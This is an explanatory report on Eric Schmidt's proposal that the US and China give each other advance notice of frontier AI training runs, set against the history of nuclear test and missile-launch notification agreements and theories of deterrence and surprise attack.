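# The "No Surprises" Rule and Nuclear Deterrence as Models for Governing Advanced AI

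## What is the "no surprises" rule, and who proposed it for AI?

A no-surprises rule is a promise between rivals to tell each other beforehand about activities that the other side might discover anyway and misread as a threat. Nuclear powers have made such promises about some missile launches and weapons tests, and since 2022 Eric Schmidt has argued that the United States and China need one for artificial intelligence. Schmidt ran Google until 2011 and chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence from 2019 to 2021. He put the idea most clearly in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, a 2024 interview with Nathan Gardels for the magazine Noema. He said that a country about to train something "completely new on the AI frontier" should have to tell the other side.

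Schmidt called this a simple requirement, and it is a modest one. It would not limit what either country builds or allow inspections. It also leaves most of the practical questions open, such as how new a model has to be, how early the message goes out and what the message contains. Schmidt proposed something modest partly because he expected treaties with China to be very hard to get. He was taking part in a Track II dialogue, an informal exchange outside official diplomacy. By his account, the talks with China had not got past generalities, and neither side had a proposal it could act on. The conversations he joined were mostly about biological and cyber threats.

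Gardels suggested a parallel with Open Skies, the arrangement under which states let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. Schmidt agreed and added that when a major nuclear power launches a ballistic missile, the others track it and know where it is going, so they don't assume it is aimed at them. As a further step, he wanted agreements on safety during powerful AI training, modeled on the four biosafety levels that laboratories use to contain contagion.

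### What a notice of training would announce

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The most expensive stage of making one is usually the training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process vast amounts of text and other data. The computation adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until the model predicts the data well. Developers don't program the resulting abilities individually. Further training shapes how the model answers people. Developers run evaluations on both unfinished and finished models to test what they can do, including dangerous things. Finally, the developer releases the model, either as a service on computers it controls or by publishing the weights, which anyone can then copy.

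All this takes long enough for somebody to send a message. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), Schmidt told an interviewer in October 2026 that a frontier model takes about six months and hundreds of millions of dollars to create and two more months to test, and that it is out of date five months after release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a policy paper, describes a frontier training run as a long, expensive project that a company begins only after much planning and many internal checks.

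A government that announces a missile launch knows roughly what the missile will do, but a government that announces a training run does not yet know what the model will be able to do. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab organised, points out that a model's capabilities are not obvious even when training ends. New ones often come to light only after safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Schmidt told Gardels much the same thing, saying that testers have to question a model chunk by chunk to find out what it has learned, and may never think of the right question.

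Private companies build most frontier models, so a state would usually be warning others about a company's training run rather than its own. Shoker and colleagues concluded that many measures between states would therefore have to involve people outside government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes one way to do this, in which companies would notify their own government of planned frontier training runs. Regulators might later require a risk assessment before each run, and eventually approve particular runs in advance, as they already do with rocket launches. Schmidt's rule would need at least the notification, or some other way for a government to learn of a run, because a government can't warn other states about a run it doesn't know about.

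### From "AI surprises" to training runs

Schmidt arrived at the 2024 wording gradually. In *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, a spring 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Schmidt (2022) argued that early talks with China or Russia should make sure that each side knows "at least in general terms, what the other is doing". He was writing about AI weapons, and thought restraint would be harder to manage than with nuclear arms because states can count warheads and know their yields, while the capabilities of an AI system keep changing and a trained system is easy to copy and hard to detect. He called for enough conversation to give the two sides a common vocabulary and some sense of each other's red lines, but not for a promise to announce anything in particular.

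Schmidt used the phrase that summer, on a panel on 22 July 2022 with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Senator Mark Warner, according to the programme of Aspen Security Forum's *A New Frontier* (2022). The fullest account of his remarks is by Hale (2022), in *AI Could Become Bigger Threat Than Nuclear Weapons, Warns Ex-Google CEO*. Schmidt asked who in the US government would work on it if Americans wanted to talk to China about "some kind of treaty around AI surprises", and whom they would call in Beijing. In the 1950s and 1960s, he said, the world worked out a "no surprise" rule about nuclear tests and eventually banned them. He went straight on to missiles, saying that whoever launches one notifies everyone, and everyone uses the flight to train their missile defences.

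He worried that suspicion would spiral. Americans who see China as corrupt or communist, and Chinese who see America as failing, will readily believe the other country is "up to something". If one side then arms or prepares, the other will do the same.

According to a news item from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, the organisation held its first Innovation Forum on 24 January 2024 with Schmidt as the guest. Patricia Jaworek, who directs NTI's nuclear policy programme, reports that he suggested another version of the rule as a first step, a "no-surprise" treaty under which governments would not hide their tests from one another. He explained that a rival could detect a secret test and that the discovery could provoke a reaction. This argument is stronger than the one from Aspen, because even one failure of secrecy is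 dangerous if the rival has no other explanation for what it has found.

The proposed rule covered something different on each occasion. At Aspen it was "AI surprises", which could mean almost anything. At the Nuclear Threat Initiative it was a test, and in Noema it was training. A training run and a test are often months apart, and a state could announce one without the other. A state that announced only the training run could conceal a test showing that the finished model was very good at breaking into foreign computer networks. If it announced only the test, its rival would already have lost the months when a warning was most useful.

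The precedent also shifts, and the difference matters. When Schmidt cites missile launches, he is using the case in which notice does the most good. A missile in flight can look like an attack, whatever it carries, and the people watching it have only minutes to decide whether it is one. Advance notice helps them decide. A nuclear test at a remote site doesn't look like an incoming strike. A rival learns from it that another country's weapons are improving, and an announcement doesn't make that news more welcome. A training run is much more like a nuclear test than a missile launch, because nothing is in the air and the suspicion Schmidt described at Aspen builds slowly.

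Schmidt has continued to call for talks since 2024, mostly in other terms. *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (Tang, 2025) reports that in July 2025 he urged countries to set technological boundaries together. He came closest to repeating the rule in a 2026 interview with Gardels, *AI & Drones*, where he said that the United States, China and Russia ought to be discussing how AI affects nuclear deterrence. But the precedent he cited was the Cold War powers' negotiation of limits on testing and delivery systems, and such limits demand more of countries than the notice required by the "no surprises" rule.

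In 2024 he put China about two years behind the United States in AI. China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he put the gap at about six months, and said that China was not America's enemy and that the two countries should talk rationally and cooperate. The smaller gap makes the rule look more like an exchange, since with a two-year gap most notices of something completely new would have gone from Washington to Beijing.

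### An earlier proposal, for drones and warships

Eighteen months before Aspen, the American defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had already worked out notices and incident rules for military AI. Their report, *AI and International Stability* (2021), was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. One of their worries was a crewless aircraft or ship that meets a rival's forces in a disputed area. It will follow its programming even where a human officer would see that the situation had changed, and its commanders may have no radio link to call it back. If it opens fire, the other side cannot tell whether a government meant it to.

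Horowitz and Scharre's remedy was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", chiefly for systems in the air and at sea. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres by their navies and arranged regular consultations. The new agreement could provide for prior notice, with states sharing information about possible deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas before they happen. It could also provide for consultation between militaries, perhaps with a hotline for responding to incidents in real time. Militaries could use the hotline to send incident notices, which are messages sent after something has gone wrong.

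They added several other measures:

- Autonomous craft could carry paint, lights, flags or radio signals that show how far they act on their own.
- States could keep such craft out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones or the flight paths of airliners.
- A state could declare, without waiting for anyone else, that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires on them.
- Nuclear powers could agree that only humans decide on a launch, and that no crewless submarine, fighter or bomber carries nuclear weapons.

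Horowitz and Scharre offered these as ideas to examine, without pressing for any one of them.

Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. They are usually voluntary, and they reduce misunderstanding through notice, communication or observation. The best-known early example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In an arms control agreement, by contrast, states promise not to develop, build, field or use a certain weapon. Schmidt's rule is a confidence-building measure, and in his 2022 essay he named such measures as the fallback if arms control for AI proved too ambitious.

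Under Schmidt's rule, an announced training run goes ahead, but notice can also form part of a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have a central body share information about the training runs that parties declare. It would also forbid runs above a compute threshold, measured by the number of operations used in training, and require written approval from inspectors for runs above a lower threshold.

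Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that confidence-building measures have a mixed record. India and China had several for their disputed border. These did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but they probably kept the death toll down, since both sides generally avoided firearms, as earlier agreements required. The United States and China signed agreements on air and naval encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. Horowitz and Scharre argued that such measures depend on shared interests and work best where breaking a rule would hurt the side that breaks it.

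Their own proposal had one advantage over Schmidt's, which is that other countries can observe compliance. Outsiders can't read an autonomous ship's code, but other navies can watch how the ship behaves and judge whether it follows the rules. A training run happens inside a building, where they can't watch it in the same way.

By 2023 the discussion had moved from military systems to general-purpose models. Participants in the workshop that Shoker and colleagues wrote up identified six groups of measures for such models: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models and systems, ways to trace where content comes from, joint red teaming and table-top exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. Several of these deal with problems that have already begun, as does the line for warnings about serious AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September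 2026. Others concern models that already exist. Schmidt's rule adds a promise to notify others before training starts, which none of the six includes.

### Notice is one thing, deterrence another

Some of the first press reports interpreted Schmidt's Aspen remarks differently. AI Business' *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach* reported him as saying that the superpowers may need a "deterrence treaty" for AI, and Vice's *Eric Schmidt Thinks AI Is as Powerful as Nukes* described his proposal as a deterrence regime similar to mutual assured destruction. However, the remarks that both outlets quoted at length are about informing others and contain no threat.

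Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by threatening harm that would outweigh its gain. Nuclear deterrence depends on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Each side therefore needs a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate, such as missiles on submarines or mobile land launchers. If one side could find and destroy all of the other's weapons at once, the threat of retaliation would be empty, and the weaker side would have a reason to fire early in a crisis. In both the 2022 essay and the 2026 interview with Gardels, Schmidt warned that AI may become good enough at finding submarines and mobile launchers to undermine second-strike forces.

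A notice works without any of this machinery, by giving a rival a harmless explanation before the rival imagines a worse one. It could therefore help even two states that cannot destroy each other. Vice objected early on that AI had not proved anywhere near as destructive as nuclear weapons, and that it had taken Hiroshima, Nagasaki and decades of test explosions to bring about nuclear restraint. The first objection weakens the case for copying MAD, which needs a threat terrible enough to restrain everyone, but it hardly affects a no-surprises rule, which needs only a rival who might be alarmed. The second is harder for Schmidt to answer, because governments may be just as slow to start giving notice until something has frightened them.

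At the January 2024 forum, Jaworek reported, Schmidt said that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward" and called deterrence and MAD "untested" in the age of AI. Fourteen months later, he proposed one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper warns against a government crash programme to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals answer a state's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging the project.

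The "no surprises" rule borrows a narrow idea from the nuclear age, prior notice meant to reassure a rival, while mutual deterrence is a broader idea that relies on threats meant to restrain one. The two can conflict, because a state that announces a large training run to a rival that practises sabotage also tells that rival when to act.

Supporters of threatening sabotage also want openness. *Superintelligence Strategy* starts with the threat, which gives a state leverage to demand inspections so that it need not rely on spies alone to decide whether an attack is justified. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on the same dangers, reverses the order. It argues that early agreements against secrecy may be critical to making a threat of sabotage work at all, because states could not otherwise trust one another to have no hidden projects. In both accounts, the threat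 depends on knowing what the rival is building. A no-surprises rule could supply some of that knowledge, but states could also adopt one without ever having threatened each other's data centres.

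## What did nuclear rivals tell each other before tests and launches?

No treaty of the 1950s or 1960s required nuclear powers to announce their nuclear tests to one another. Governments first banned some nuclear explosions and then limited the size of others. The United States and the Soviet Union did not bring into force a detailed duty to announce some of the explosions that were still legal until 1990. At Aspen, Schmidt described a different order, in which a "no surprise" rule on tests eventually led to a ban. Rivals began promising notice of missile launches earlier, in 1971, and have since promised to announce more and more of them. The nuclear powers never agreed to stop test-firing their long-range missiles.

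### Nuclear tests: bans first, notice later

In the 1950s, the closest thing to advance notice of a nuclear test was a safety warning. Before its large Pacific explosions, the United States declared danger zones and told ships and aircraft to stay out. The zones did not always protect sailors. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini reached the crew of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat outside the zone. From late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a voluntary moratorium on testing. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a device on 1 September. The announcement was a form of prior notice, but no agreement required it and it reassured nobody.

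The first test treaty followed in August 1963. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a Pacific Forum study of launch notices, traces both this treaty and the hotline to the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It leaves underground tests legal and does not require parties to announce them. The only notice it requires is three months' warning before a party withdraws. Testing moved underground and went on for decades. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), states have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in all, and the United States set off more than half of them.

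In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), which diplomats call the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It caps underground tests at a yield of 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not come into force until 11 December 1990, by which time the two sides had added a long protocol on verification, the means by which one side checks that the other's statements are true and complete. The protocol contains the most demanding notice rule that the superpowers accepted for weapons tests, and it works like a countdown:

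- By 1 June each year, each side tells the other how many tests above 35 kilotons, and how many above 50, it plans for the next calendar year.
- At least 200 days before a test that the other side has a right to check, the testing side sends the planned date, the location, the depth of the hole and the type of rock. It also states whether the yield will exceed 35 or 50 kilotons.
- Within 20 days the other side replies whether it will measure the shock wave underground, record the explosion at seismic stations in the testing country, or inspect the site.
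- If the other side is coming, the testing side sends it a description of the local geology at least 120 days before the test.
- At least 48 hours ahead, the testing side gives the planned time of the explosion to the nearest second. Afterwards it reports the actual time to the nearest tenth of a second.

The 200 days' notice let each side check that the other's tests stayed within the 150-kiloton limit. Foreign technicians needed the time to ship in their equipment and place sensors in a hole near the bomb. Much shorter notice would have been enough to make clear that a tremor in Nevada was not an attack. Tests that needed no checking mostly needed no notice, so a government could generally explode a device of less than 35 kilotons without telling anyone, even though 35 kilotons is more than twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The exception applied in years with few large tests, when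 the other side could choose to measure one or two of the biggest that did take place.

The rule was hardly ever used. The rights to check applied only to tests held 200 days or more after the treaty came into force, or from the end of June 1991. The Soviet Union had held its last test in October 1990, and the United States stopped testing in September 1992. The 200-day notice therefore covered about fifteen months of American testing and no Soviet tests.

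It also bound only two countries. On 11 May 1998 India exploded three nuclear devices under the Rajasthan desert, and two days later it exploded two more. Indian engineers had hidden their preparations from American spy satellites, and Washington learned of the first explosions when India announced them. Pakistan carried out its own tests before the end of the month. Neither country had promised to give notice. India had joined the 1963 treaty, but that treaty permits underground tests. The two governments agreed at Lahore in February 1999 to work out a system for notifying each other of missile tests, as Alberque and colleagues recount. Their only promise about nuclear explosions was to keep to their moratoriums unless extraordinary events forced them to test again.

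North Korea announced on 3 October 2006 that it would conduct its first nuclear test, did so on 9 October, and was under United Nations sanctions within a week. Other governments objected to North Korea having the bomb; they had not been worried about mistaking the test for something else.

States have never had a general duty to announce nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, so it needs no rule on announcing them. Its protocol invites states to report any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more, if possible beforehand, because a large mining blast could look like a nuclear test on monitoring instruments. This is a no-surprises rule, but it is voluntary and applies to conventional explosives.

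### Missile launches, 1971 to 1989

The practice of giving notice of missile launches came out of the strategic arms talks that began in 1969. According to Alberque and colleagues, the Soviets wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans proposed that each side report nuclear accidents and interference with its warning systems, and announce missile launches in the other's direction. Much of what the Americans proposed was included in the accidents agreement the two governments signed in Washington on 30 September 1971.

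Article 4 of the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* requires each side to notify the other in advance of any planned missile launch that will go "beyond its national territory in the direction of the other Party". The article sets no minimum notice period and does not list what the notification should contain. It also excluded many launches. The Soviet Union fired many of its test missiles at Kamchatka, on its own Pacific coast, so they never left Soviet territory. American missiles launched from California towards the Marshall Islands left national territory, but not in the direction of the Soviet Union.

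The same agreement covers incidents more fully. Article 2 requires each side to tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. Article 3 requires notice when warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when someone appears to be interfering with those systems. This duty is unusual because the government sending the notice may have done nothing and may itself be alarmed. The two sides were to use the hotline for urgent messages. France in 1976 and Britain in 1977 signed similar accident agreements with Moscow, but without the article on missile launches.

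The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required a second, weaker kind of notice. Each navy had to issue the standard warnings to mariners and pilots three to five days before doing anything on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as landing a missile in the ocean. These warnings only mark out an area to avoid for a certain time. They need not mention a missile, so a foreign analyst has to guess whether the hazard is a warhead or a gunnery exercise.

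The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have gone somewhat further, but the United States never ratified it. Its notice rule exempted single launches that stayed within national territory, as well as all launches from submarines. According to the historical note in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, none of these arrangements covered every launch of a strategic missile. Strategic missiles are either intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) or submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs).

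Ronald Reagan proposed in 1982 that the United States and the Soviet Union announce all missile launches, whatever their direction. For several years nothing came of it, partly because the Soviet side refused to consider such measures apart from a full arms treaty. In 1983 a congressional working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner called for "crisis control centres" in both capitals to handle routine notices and serve as a reliable channel in an emergency. On 15 September 1987 the two countries' foreign ministers signed an agreement to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow.

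Friedersdorf (1988), in *Letter dated 8 March 1988 addressed to the President of the Conference*, passed the text to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. It describes something close to a pair of fax offices. Each government runs and staffs its own centre, and two satellite circuits connect them. Moscow writes in Russian and Washington in English. The first messages to be sent were the launch notices required by the 1971 and 1972 agreements, and the two sides could add others as they reached new agreements. Each side may also send other messages as a display of goodwill. Messages stay confidential unless both agree otherwise, and representatives of the centres meet at least once a year. Officials did not need to set up a new channel for each later agreement, and when a notice arrived, trained staff were expecting it.

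The two countries settled the launch agreement quickly in the end. In May 1988 the United States suggested taking the notice rule out of the unfinished strategic arms treaty and signing it separately. According to a White House statement of 31 May in the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviets agreed on the Sunday and offered a draft very similar to the American one. The ministers signed two days later.

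Under the 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of every ICBM and SLBM launch, including launches that stay within its own territory. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. It is valid for four days from the planned date, and the sender does not have to send a correction if the launch slips within those four days or never happens. For a launch from a submarine, the sender only has to name a sea or one quarter of an ocean, so the other side learns very little about where the submarine is. The sender also decides how large to draw the impact area. The agreement does not require the hour of launch, the type of missile, the number of warheads or the purpose of the flight.

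This was enough for a radar crew to match what it saw with what it had been told, and it gave away few secrets. The START I treaty of 1991 extended the duty to strategic missiles that carry objects into space. It also required each side to name the type of missile and the frequencies on which the missile would broadcast its flight data, and to share those data with the other side. The rules on flight data lapsed in December 2009, and the follow-on treaty, New START, did not carry them over. The 1988 agreement has no end date, although either side can leave with 12 months' notice.

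Large exercises can cause alarm too, since a real attack could begin under cover of one. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, which James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze signed in Wyoming in September 1989, requires 14 days' notice. But it covers only one exercise a year on each side, and that exercise must include heavy bombers. Each side has to disclose when the exercise will begin, but not its location, size or length.

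### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The month before, the Norwegian foreign ministry had told Russia and other countries about the launch, but the message did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars.

The radar station at Olenegorsk, near Murmansk, picked up the rocket soon after it took off. It was larger and climbed much higher than earlier Norwegian research rockets, and to the crew it looked like a Trident missile fired from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Russian planners had long worried that one warhead exploding at high altitude could blind their radars just before the main attack, so even a single missile could be the start of a nuclear war. The crew passed the warning up the chain of command.

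The alarm reached the "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal that connects the Russian president with his commanders. By the usual account, Boris Yeltsin conferred with his defence minister and the chief of the general staff while they followed the rocket's course. After several minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and the alert ended. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch, as the scientists had planned. Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

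Writers disagree about how dangerous those minutes were. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, ranked the episode among the worst moments of the nuclear age. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, argued in 1997 that the danger had been exaggerated and that the Russian system had worked, because the people in charge waited for better information and got it. Much of the story about the briefcase also comes from Yeltsin himself, who was then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had good reason to want to appear in command. Sokov's view seems better supported, since relations with Washington were fairly good that winter and a single rocket gave Moscow little reason to fire.

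Norway had warned the Russian government about the launch, but the warning never reached the radar crew. The agreements described above covered American and Soviet launches, so they did not apply to a Norwegian research rocket. The notice therefore went by ordinary diplomatic post rather than through an office whose staff handled launch notices, and it got lost somewhere in the Russian bureaucracy.

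### A bigger scheme that failed

Alberque and colleagues list the incident among several crises that made both governments want more openness about missiles than the 1988 agreement provided. In September 1998, Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed to share data from their early-warning systems. Two documents followed in 2000. The first would have set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work side by side around the clock, so a Russian officer who saw a puzzling track could have asked an American colleague in the same building. The second would have required notice before and after launches and extended the requirement to space rockets and many shorter-range missiles.

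The centre never opened. The two governments quarrelled over money, taxes and legal liability. After 2001 George W. Bush gave missile defence priority over joint risk reduction, and Russia refused to carry out the wider notice scheme while the United States pursued missile defence plans in Europe. Talks resumed under Barack Obama but gradually ended.

Meanwhile, the 1988 agreement, a promise to send three facts a day ahead, continued with no reported interruption and outlived every more ambitious plan to build on it. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive systems tend to fail for lack of shared interests. Their conclusion rests on a handful of cases, and the larger scheme was hurt by being tied to missile defence, perhaps the most bitter dispute between the two countries at the time.

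### Notice beyond the superpowers

At Aspen, Schmidt also said that whoever launches a missile notifies everyone. In practice, most launch notices go to one particular rival. The main arrangements differ a good deal in what they cover:

| Agreement | Launches covered | Minimum notice | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States–Soviet Union, 1988 | All ICBMs and SLBMs | 24 hours | Shorter-range missiles |
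| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | None fixed | Voluntary; China, Pakistan and North Korea are outside |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | 72 hours before a five-day launch window | Cruise missiles; launches from submerged submarines |
| China–Russia, 2009 | Ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km in certain directions; space rockets | 24 hours | Each side may skip two launches a year |

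The Hague Code of Conduct comes closest to what Schmidt described. It grew out of efforts to slow the spread of missile technology, and about 150 states subscribe to it. They promise to tell one another the general class of each missile or space rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. They also report once a year on their missile policies, their test sites and the previous year's launches.

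Russia began sending notices under the Code in 2004 and stopped in 2008. According to the Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*, Moscow had complained that the United States and others were not doing the same. In 2010, the United States agreed to announce its commercial and NASA space launches and "the majority" of its strategic missile launches, which is less than the Code calls for. Subscribers keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well either country complies today.

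India and Pakistan have the longest minimum notice in the table, and they need it more than most because missiles can cross their shared border in minutes. Unlike the American and Soviet agreement, theirs also limits the tests themselves. Neither country may launch a test missile from within 40 kilometres of the border or the Line of Control in Kashmir, and no test missile may land within 75 kilometres of either line. Officials in New Delhi and Islamabad told Alberque and colleagues that the other side had failed to announce launches it should have announced.

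The worst failure between India and Pakistan involved a weapon that their agreement does not cover. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. India could not have given prior notice of an accident, but it could have notified Pakistan at once through hotlines set up for that purpose. It did not use them. It acknowledged the launch about two days later, and some Pakistani leaders still believe that it was deliberate.

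China and Russia agreed to notify each other of missile launches because China usually test-fires its ICBMs to the north or northeast, towards Russia. During the Cold War neither country gave the other any launch notice, even after their troops fought on the border in 1969. In 2008 Vladimir Putin told Bush that his foreign minister was working hard on an agreement, and the two governments signed it in October 2009. It covers Chinese missiles fired in any direction from west through north to northeast, and Russian missiles fired in several directions from northeast round to south. The launching country must send a second notice within 48 hours of the launch. The agreement also lets each side skip notice of some launches, a notable exception in a rule against surprises, presumably so that it can keep its most secret tests to itself. The limits on direction are becoming less adequate, because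 in 2021 China tested a weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth and could reach Russia from the opposite side.

In 2020 the two countries extended the agreement until December 2030. China has therefore accepted a formal duty to give launch notice, with deadlines and required contents, but it has not accepted such a duty to the United States.

### What notice exists in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had required the two countries to notify each other constantly about where their missiles and bombers were and what they were doing with them, and that duty ended with the treaty. The 1988 agreement on launches and the 1989 agreement on exercises survive because, as the State Department confirmed in 2025, both are independent of New START. Russia had stopped carrying out New START three years before it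 expired, but said it was still announcing launches.

In November 2024, Russia even notified the United States before a real attack, when it fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Washington learned from the notice that the missile was not headed for the United States, though the notice did nothing to protect the people of Dnipro.

Evidence that the notices have continued since February 2026 is weaker. Governments keep the messages secret, and Alberque and colleagues infer that both sides still comply because neither has accused the other of stopping. This inference is reasonable, since the two sides readily accuse each other of other things, but the lack of accusations doesn't establish how complete the notices are.

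The United States and China have no agreement to notify each other of launches. A 2014 memorandum on major military activities is non-binding and does not oblige either side to announce any particular activity. Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons for Chinese reluctance. American intelligence could use a notice to know when to watch, and a full set of notices would draw attention to how often China tests. In 2021, China fired more ballistic missiles in tests than the rest of the world combined. China also needs an agreement with Washington less than one with Moscow, because it does not normally test towards the east and American test missiles in the Pacific do not fly towards China. It does publish the usual warnings to pilots and mariners.

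On 25 September 2024 China fired an ICBM more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. The Chinese government said it had informed "relevant countries" beforehand. According to press reports, these were the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it. In May 2026, Alberque and colleagues saw the notice as a hopeful sign and a possible basis for a formal agreement.

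Two months later China gave notice again, and this time the notice itself drew complaints. A Chinese nuclear submarine launched a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific at 12:01 p.m. on 6 July 2026, according to the navy's statement in The Jakarta Post's *China says successfully conducted test missile launch in Pacific Ocean* (2026). Geo News' *China says successfully conducted test missile launch in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reported that Beijing again said it had told the relevant countries. Beijing described the launch as routine annual training aimed at nobody. NPR's *China test-launches a ballistic missile in the South Pacific* (2026) reported criticism from Australia, Japan and New Zealand.

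The State Department's objection was more specific. A spokesperson told Frontado (2026), in *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, that the message had arrived only hours before the launch and lacked key details that established nuclear powers expect. If that is right, China gave less than the 24 hours' notice that Washington and Moscow have promised each other since 1988. But China has never made that promise to the United States, so it broke no rule. Even its agreement with Russia appears not to cover a missile heading for the southern Pacific. A few hours is still enough to alert a radar crew, as long as somebody passes the message on, and nobody reported mistaking the launch for an attack. The notice served its most basic purpose, which was to prevent a false alarm, but the governments that received it were still angry.

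The record is less clear for nuclear explosions. At the end of October 2025, Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the department does not test warheads; the Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosions, and others took it to mean missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question. Rivals could not tell from the announcement what the United States was about to do.

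During 2026 the United States also accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The available seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association. The 1996 treaty would allow short-notice inspections in such cases, but it cannot take effect until the United States and eight other states ratify it. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, wants nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites so that each can see that the others are not cheating. Similar measures may be under discussion. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites.

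The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, but *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, called in November 2026 for new tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand them. If Trump ordered a test, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty would matter again. It renews every five years unless a party ends it. While it lasts, Russia has the right to measure at least one American test, however small, in any year with testing, unless the two governments agree otherwise. Read literally, the protocol would oblige Washington to give Moscow 200 days' notice of that test, but would not require it to notify China, whose alleged testing Washington cites.

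## How does advance notice make war less likely?

Two governments that would both rather have peace can still go to war if each thinks the other is about to attack. Advance notice gives each of them less reason to think so. The classic account is by Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether two rational opponents could end up fighting only because of what each expected the other to expect.

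### Striking out of fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and either could fire in self-defence.

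A simple version of the problem needs only three numbers. Let peace be worth 1 to a state. Striking first is worth a, whatever the rival does, and waiting and then suffering an attack is worth b, which is less than a. If the state puts the chance of an attack at p, waiting is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × b on average. Striking is the better choice when a is larger than that, which happens when

p > (1 − a) / (1 − b)

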